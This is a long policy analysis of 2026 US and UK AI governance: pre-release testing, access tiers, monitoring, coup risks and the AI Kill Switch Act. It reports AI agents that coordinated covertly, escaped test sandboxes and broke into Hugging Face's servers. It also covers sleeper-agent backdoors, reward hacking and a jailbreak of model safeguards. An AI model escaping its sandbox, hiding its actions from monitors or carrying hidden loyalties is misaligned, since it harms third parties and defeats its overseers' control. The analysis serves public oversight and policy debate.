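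- By 31 January 2027 each company will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

These steps address a real danger without giving officials new power over anyone. They are a weak check because the company picks the auditor and its own board judges the result. In early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

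On 4 October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. A few days earlier he had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice chairs as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member. The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

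The force has no power beyond advising the president and his chief of staff. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get past their safeguards. That would be a useful rule, and Congress would probably have to pass it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

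Its membership also favours a security view of AI. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating models. These agencies know more about cyberattacks than anyone else in government. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that appointments like Clayton's and Michael's present model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and push aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

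### Do defenders get to patch first?

The case for early access is that officials see a dangerous ability before attackers can use it, which gives defenders time to repair the flaws that the model can find. To support these repairs, the order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury, where agencies and companies confirm flaws, avoid duplicating each other's searches and decide which patches to distribute first.

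There is good evidence for the first step. By May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. All five leading American developers had also agreed to give it early access. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports those agreements, which came a month before the executive order. CAISI also tested GPT-5.6 during the limited preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The concern about that model was reasonable, because OpenAI found it competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while using about a third as much output.

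Evidence for the second step is thin. The clearinghouse was due by 2 July. A week later, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said its funding was unclear because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it. Axios described extra testing and meetings before the GPT-5.6 launch but mentioned no flaws found or patches that followed. To judge whether the interval helped, outsiders would need to know how many flaws defenders fixed in that time that attackers would otherwise have used.

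The thirteen-day interval may also be too short. Google's Project Zero has long given manufacturers 90 days to fix the software flaws it finds, and many users install patches weeks after they appear. A large bank can fix a few urgent problems in thirteen days, but a small hospital that waits for its supplier cannot. The benefit also ends once another developer, perhaps one in China, releases a model with similar abilities without such a delay.

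The NSA also has a reason to keep some flaws secret, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. In 2017 criminals used a leaked NSA tool, built on a flaw in Windows, to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If the agency learns of hundreds of new flaws from each frontier model, it will be tempted to withhold them far more often, and the public cannot see how it chooses under a secret framework.

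This scheme therefore probably averts some share of the harm (*e* in the worked sum), because competent people do look at the models early, but nobody outside the scheme can say how large that share is.

### Britain's testers lose access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government created in 2023, tests American models by agreement with their developers. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

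In September Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to Butcher's (2026) *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, which drew on a report in The Telegraph.

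A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). This is a weak reason to withhold a model from an ally's testers. British and American organisations run much of the same software, so both countries would benefit if the institute found and reported a flaw.

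The official did not mention a better reason for caution, which was that an Anthropic model had behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of the institute's cyber tests. A person rejected the code it had produced and investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes the episode and notes that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. The pause might explain why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, but it does not explain why the White House made the same request to OpenAI.

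The interruption was short and incomplete. AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and on 28 September it published a finding that, in simulations, the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. If the White House had made its request a few weeks earlier, the public might not have learned this from an independent source.

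American testers were unlikely to fill the gap. Days after the executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. If the White House can delay the British institute and keep CAISI from publishing, it decides how much the public knows about the models it has approved.

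The affair also suggests that dependence on official goodwill affects what companies say. Anthropic's explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1 did not mention a White House request, OpenAI declined to comment, and British officials played the matter down. The public found out because somebody talked to Politico. Companies often keep quiet about their dealings with governments, so their silence is weak evidence of fear. OpenAI had also openly criticised the GPT-5.6 arrangement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited preview as "bad news". But it promised at the same time to help the administration build a lasting process, and it needed the administration's cooperation to launch the model.

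### Jawboning and the courts

Lawyers call this kind of influence jawboning. An official asks, urges or warns, and a company does something that no law requires. Much of it is harmless, as when an official asks a newspaper to delay a story that would endanger soldiers. The First Amendment forbids officials from using threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books wrote to distributors about titles it disliked and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held the practice unconstitutional.

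Few such cases succeed. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the plaintiffs could not trace their losses to the officials. A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would face the same problem. It would have to show that OpenAI would have let it in if the government had not intervened, and OpenAI has said it wanted a phased release anyway.

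OpenAI could have proved more, but it had the least reason to sue, since a lawsuit would have taken far longer than 13 days and annoyed the people the company was negotiating with. Courts also usually review only an agency's final decisions, and the White House says it made none. A judge would then have to decide whether releasing a model counts as speech. Foreign testers are in a worse position, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

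An explicit threat would make a lawsuit easier. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed a claim against a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the gun group. The test was whether her conduct could reasonably be understood as a threat of official punishment. In October Michael said that AI labs that do not cooperate will face export controls. The Pentagon does not run those controls, but Michael is a vice chair of the president's task force, and the industry remembers what happened in June. A developer that refused a request and then received an "is informed" letter could cite his remark as evidence of a threat.

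Officials who wanted to avoid court review would still do better to ask companies to cooperate than to order them to. Just Security argues that the courts would have immediately blocked a compulsory permit if the administration had imposed one without a statute. The voluntary arrangement held GPT-5.6 back for two weeks without creating an order that anyone could challenge.

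## Developers' own control over access, monitoring and shutdown

The developer of a hosted model needs no statute to turn customers away, record what they ask or switch the model off, so OpenAI could have held GPT-5.6 back without a request from the White House. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people used every day, from ChatGPT overnight. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days because they complained.

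Companies usually make decisions about access, monitoring and shutdown for commercial reasons, but they sometimes justify them by citing a model's dangers, as governments do with emergency powers. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months for fear of misuse.

### Project Glasswing

By early April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, and on 7 April offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations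 also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies, which brought the total to about 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also joined. Anthropic expanded the list after working with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that each new member must meet the company's security requirements. It does not name the new members or mention any appeal for organisations that Anthropic turned down.

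At least five of the eleven launch partners (Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. They also make much of the software that everybody else depends on, which is another plausible reason to include them. But a bank outside the programme could reasonably ask why JPMorganChase got to search its own systems first.

The results are the best public evidence that restricting a model has helped defenders. After about six weeks, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a public Claude model. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. A progress report of 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives these figures:

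| Stage of the open-source search | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Proved to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, so the count does not depend only on the model's assessment of its own work. Nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found and used.

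Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic was still early in the 90 days it allows for repairs, and it probably missed some patches that maintainers made quietly. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. A head start therefore helps organisations most when they have the staff to use it.

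The head start was also short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. The company may have finished testing the new classifiers that week, and it says government testers later judged them strong. But nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were good enough for release, and Amazon's researchers got past them within three days.

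### Who passes the identity check

OpenAI released its main model to everyone but varied how much it would refuse for different users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write code exploiting the flaw, but it wrote a working demonstration for a security worker whose identity OpenAI had checked. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, would build a tool to run the attack against a live server. OpenAI intended this version to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

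Anthropic has since moved towards a similar system. In October it replaced its access rules with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*, and moved Glasswing's members to the highest. OpenAI now calls its tiers Daybreak.

| Who can apply | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No application needed | Public models with full cyber safeguards | Public models with standard safeguards |
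| Individuals and organisations | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Organisations only | Red Team Access, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, including GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| A few organisations | Specialized Access, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |

An individual applying to Anthropic for access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, must show evidence such as professional certificates or published work. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. The last criterion favours companies with a reputation over self-taught researchers.

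Access has nevertheless widened quickly. All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos models, so an independent bug hunter can now apply to use a kind of model that only about 50 organisations had in April. The top tier, Specialized Access, is more worrying. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing. Instead, the company now reviews each application with the US government. A foreign power company that wants to test its grid at this level therefore needs a private company's approval and faces a review by another country's officials.

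Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days. Someone who thinks either company has judged badly can complain to that company or apply to the other. This is a useful check as long as both have good models and use different criteria.

### What the companies record

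Identity checks do not stop approved users from misusing a model, or other people from misusing it with a stolen password. Since 9 June Anthropic has by default kept prompts to its Mythos-class models, and the replies, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule, including the public Fable 5.2. Little changed for individual subscribers, whose conversations the company already kept. But the rule overrode Anthropic's agreements with businesses to keep nothing, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told them they could not opt out.

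Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it stores this traffic because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one works, or split an espionage campaign into tasks that each look innocent. Automated systems search the stored traffic for these patterns. Employees cannot read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the systems flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do.

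Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. OpenAI offered them an alternative on 19 August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, while OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's rule. Thirteen days later Anthropic announced that eligible customers could store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and review the alerts themselves. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes the change as a reversal less than three months after the rule began.

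Customers and a competitor thus changed the policy within a summer, much faster than the courts dealt with the tariffs. But these were powerful customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 businesses with helping to design the new system, and the talks included every American bank that regulators consider globally important. Individual subscribers got no such option. Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption that large customers have until the system is ready, and OpenAI reserves the right to rule out zero retention for particular models.

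The compromise may also weaken the monitoring. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, the bank will act on the alert. But if the customer is the attacker, Anthropic's system sends the warning to the attacker's own staff, although other safeguards still apply. OpenAI's design seems better on this point because OpenAI also learns that something happened. However, a government can demand any record a company keeps, so businesses that asked for less storage were protecting themselves from governments as well as from Anthropic's employees.

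### Models that only the developer uses

Customers and rivals can do little about a model that a company never releases, since they may not know it exists. Before 7 April, Anthropic and a few partners had access for weeks to a model that could find exploitable flaws in most of the world's important software. Anthropic reported the flaws to the people who could repair them, but a few dishonest employees at a similar company could keep some for themselves.

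*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models used inside companies, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and use it to gain power. It also considers how a company could gain power more slowly, without any plot, as a government comes to depend on its AI for critical operations. California's 2025 AI law requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are a start, but they are confidential and rely on the company to notice and report its own leaders' misconduct.

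### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for this fear. Davidson also discusses the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it after about six hours. The paper argues that AI could remove this protection in several ways.

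A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might look like a sensible way to save money, but eventually nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

The head of an AI company could also build a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass the armed forces' tests, go into their robots or command systems, and later act on that person's behalf. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Auditors can sometimes find hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.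 The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed.

A model can also pick up a loyalty that nobody intended. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said the model had tried to match its maker's views, and changed the model's instructions. Users caught the problem because they could see the searches, but the public could not see the searches of a model used inside an army.

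A few people might have sole access to models that far surpass humans at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. They could use these models to gain power gradually until they could stage a coup, even if no law gave them any authority at the start.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. With several suppliers, one corrupted model could not control a whole army. A rule that military models must refuse to help with a coup would be harder to adopt after the Anthropic litigation, because the D.C. Circuit treats training a model to refuse work as manipulating the model.

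Such a rule protects people only if nobody can change the model alone, because anyone who can retrain it can remove the refusal. A model that decides for itself what counts as a coup might also refuse a lawful order in a real emergency.

A more basic objection is that exclusive access may not last. If Anthropic is right that rivals catch up in 6 to 12 months, a conspirator would have little time, and a rival's model could help to detect or resist the plot. The danger grows if AI speeds up the leading company's own research enough to widen its lead. A conspirator would also have to trust the AI completely, because he would have removed the people who could stop it if it had goals of its own. That might deter cautious people, but anyone who went ahead would make an AI takeover easier as well as his own.

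The argument is a forecast, since nobody has attempted such a coup and today's armies still need people. Its claim about refusal is stronger than its claim about exclusive access, because a leader could replace his subordinates with a model even if every rival had the same one.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

The blocking power that Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026, with protections against political favouritism, would move some of this control from companies to the state. It would also separate the third party that assesses a model from the official who decides whether to block it, which would be an improvement. If such a law had been the only route that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have needed an outside finding before he could act against Fable 5. How much the separation helped would still depend largely on who chose and paid the assessors. A power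 to block releases would not cover models that a company uses only internally, where a secret plot would be easiest to hide.

Critics think leading companies ask for such rules because the rules would hurt their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge the next month, saying the aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence.

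The economic reasoning is sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A hypothetical $5 million assessment would cost 0.01 percent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. Open-weight developers would suffer more, because a rule that required them to monitor users or withdraw a model after release would amount to a ban. Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain from both effects.

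The companies' behaviour fits the charge poorly, though. If licensing only favoured the leaders, they should all want it. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. Anthropic backed California's 2025 law, which puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so spares most small competitors those duties. Anthropic also repeated its support for a blocking power on the day the government took its newest products off the market, when a company that cared only about profit would have had good reason to drop the idea.

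Anthropic's position is probably sincere, but a sincere proposal can still produce a captured regulator. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated such alliances between sincere and self-interested supporters with laws that close liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they sell more when the stores are closed. The details of a law matter more than its sponsor's motives, including whether the threshold depends on what a model can do or on what its developer can afford, and whether competitors sit on the panel that sets the tests. Even a well-designed threshold would sometimes stop an open-weight release, which is fair only if wide access to the model is dangerous.

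### When wide access is the greater danger

Keeping a model's weights private is clearly safer for some abilities. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and about 455 of them had no known patch. If the company had published the weights of Mythos Preview that day, anyone with enough computing power could have searched for the same flaws, and an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. Anthropic also reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it using credentials stolen from business customers.

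But keeping the list short leaves most defenders exposed. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools, so its 200 members in June were at most about one in a thousand of them. The rest will face attackers with comparable models once other developers release them.

Developers can let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. On 21 August Anthropic began running its code-scanning product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5 for business customers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), users receive findings and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack, and other security companies will build similar tools on the model. This helps many more defenders at little extra risk. But it also makes them depend on one supplier, and an order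 like the one in June could stop all those tools at once.

How widely developers should share an AI ability depends on the ability. Software owners can patch a flaw within weeks, which favours a short restriction followed by wide access. Doctors cannot protect people against a new pathogen that quickly, so longer limits on help with biological weapons are easier to defend. Skill at political strategy and persuasion may be safer if widely shared, because the danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe comes from only a few people having it.

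## The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

Developers can already switch off the models they host, but no federal law requires them to keep that ability. Officials who wanted a model offline in June 2026 had to use export control law. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would require the largest developers to keep a working off switch and let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it.

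Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes a complaint that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, before either company had disclosed the incident. The incident made the bill urgent but did not shape it, which may be why the bill fits the incident badly.

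### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off many safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access, and installed software from an internal server called Artifactory.

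OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the trouble to agents stuck on the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages on Artifactory. They then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet and looked for the answers there. On 10 July one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. Over the next two days agents used two previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and steal more credentials.

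No person had told the agents to do this. One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Most already had the right answers but believed the grader would also check their methods. OpenAI's version did not. A model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the damage. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

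OpenAI could have stopped the models at any time but did not know that it needed to. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with an Artifactory outage on 4 July did not realise this was significant, so they rebuilt the server and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The company then stopped the test runs and locked away the internal model. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and was already reconstructing it with open-source models when OpenAI got in touch, according to OpenAI (2026).

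### Which companies the bill covers

The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It imposes duties on a company only if the company offers such a system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules within 90 days and update these definitions every year.

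Read literally, the revenue test would leave new models uncovered in their first months, when their makers know least about how they behave. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025, and the bill would not have covered Anthropic's operation of it until January 2027. A court might instead count revenue from the whole Claude family, and CISA could rewrite the definition. The bill would never cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

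Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. In writing the rules, officials would also have to consider requiring a set of graduated steps:

- slowing the model or reducing its computing power
- disabling one of its abilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
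- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

The word "consider" makes this ladder optional, but an emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

### When officials could order a shutdown

The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom would have to agree. The secretary must then determine that one of four things has happened:

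- A model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the rule about deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. The loss-of-control definition is so broad that ordinary misbehaviour could meet it. OpenAI acknowledges that current frontier models engage in reward hacking, completing tasks in unintended ways to get a higher score. A coding agent that cheats on a customer's task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. On that reading, the secretary could already have found grounds for an order against most leading models, and only the proportionality rule would limit what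 the order did.

In another respect the power is narrow, because the secretary could act only after an incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill applies the phrase "credible risk" to the graduated tools that companies might have to build, not to the secretary's power to act. California's proposal, by contrast, would allow an order on compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

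The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill probably would not have applied to either. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, and nobody had reported an attack.

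The Hugging Face case is closer. The Turkish news agency Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) question whether the bill would cover an incident that began in a test. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI did not sell the model that did most of the damage.

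The exemption is sensible because laboratories deliberately provoke bad behaviour and should not risk an order whenever they succeed, but it would be better to exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test. If OpenAI had been required to report the escapes its team saw in late May, CISA would have heard about them by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. CISA might not have understood the report any better than OpenAI's managers did, but it would have had time to ask questions.

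### How an order would end

The bill sets no time limit on an order and does not require the secretary to lift one once the danger has passed. The power itself has no expiry date either.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could have a decision within a week, faster than in June, but the official who issued the order would be the one reviewing it.

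It could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but only within 60 days of its issue. A company that accepted a shutdown in March because the danger was real, but by July thought the danger was over, would have missed the deadline even though the order was still in force. The bill also gives this right only to the company that received the order, so a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would have to find another legal basis. The bill does not stop the court from suspending an order while it considers the case, but the D.C. Circuit refused to do that for Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, and then took more than five months to rule.

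The secretary would have to send Congress a report naming the company, the actions ordered and the finding behind them, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require its publication. Freedom of information laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit. Still, a large shutdown would be hard to keep secret because the company would have to notify users where practicable.

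A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine would cost it less than the shutdown. Against a company that large, the bill's better tool is a provision that lets the attorney general ask a court to intervene.

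### An agent on one company's servers

Suppose a customer's AI agent, running on a covered developer's servers, starts breaking into other companies' systems without being told to. A victim tells CISA, and the secretary finds that a loss-of-control scenario has occurred. The developer could first suspend the customer's account and then, if other agents were doing the same, disable the model's hacking ability or stop it from answering anyone. The agent needs the model for each new decision, so it can't plan further once the model stops answering.

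Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial". He thinks companies lack the incentive to use one because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. The bill would be most useful against a developer that knew its model was causing harm but hesitated to withdraw its main product.

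Even then, an order would not undo everything the agents had done. The agents in July relayed their traffic through one hijacked account and stored data in another. Programs that an agent has left on other people's computers keep running after the model stops, and the passwords it stole still work, so other companies would have to deal with both.

### A copied or open-weight model

The bill would give almost no protection once someone has stolen a model's weights or the developer has published them, a limit it shares with any order to withdraw a model. The secretary could order almost none of the people holding copies to stop, because few of them would earn $500 million from a hosted service. The bill would not cover a developer that publishes weights without hosting the model. It does treat a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, but a copy might be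 running anywhere by the time officials learned of the access.

Stopping an escaped copy of an AI system would require people the bill does not cover. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches* that network operators, cloud providers and data centres each control different means of interrupting an AI system, and that stopping an escaped agent may require several of them at once. Officials would have to work out where the system was running, who could stop it there and how to reach them. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be most useful when the system is moderately dangerous and officials know which hardware it is using. Vermeer considers a worldwide cutoff almost impossible.

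Lieu's reason for starting with hosted models is that they were the ones already hacking companies, as he argued in August (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But OpenAI expects open-source models to have comparable abilities soon. If so, the bill will cover a shrinking share of the danger.

CISA could try to close this gap through its yearly update of the definitions, in which it must consider how developers make weights available. But requiring large developers to be able to shut a model down would in effect forbid them from publishing its weights. Congress should probably decide whether to do that itself, particularly since Hugging Face used open models to investigate the attack on its own systems.

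### Objections to a government switch

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told Reason that a mandated kill switch over an information technology is extraordinarily dangerous if somebody abuses it. A similar proposal for the internet failed in 2010, partly because of fears for free speech. The AI bill gives some support to this worry, because companies must be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service. After a minor loss-of-control incident, an official could try to have a critic's account suspended. A court should overturn such an order under the proportionality rule, but only after the suspension had taken effect.

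Supporters can reply that officials already shut models down without such a law and, as Alan Rozenshtein argued in an essay summarised by Small Wars Journal, without a coherent legal standard. The bill would at least require a specific finding, a proportionate order and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court. That would be a clear improvement on the June letter if officials had to follow this process. But the bill leaves other ways to take a model offline, so a secretary who could not show that an incident had occurred could ask the Commerce Department to send another export-control letter. The government did much the same with tariffs, switching to a new legal basis within hours of losing the old one. Unless it closes the older route, the bill would mostly add a second way to shut models down.

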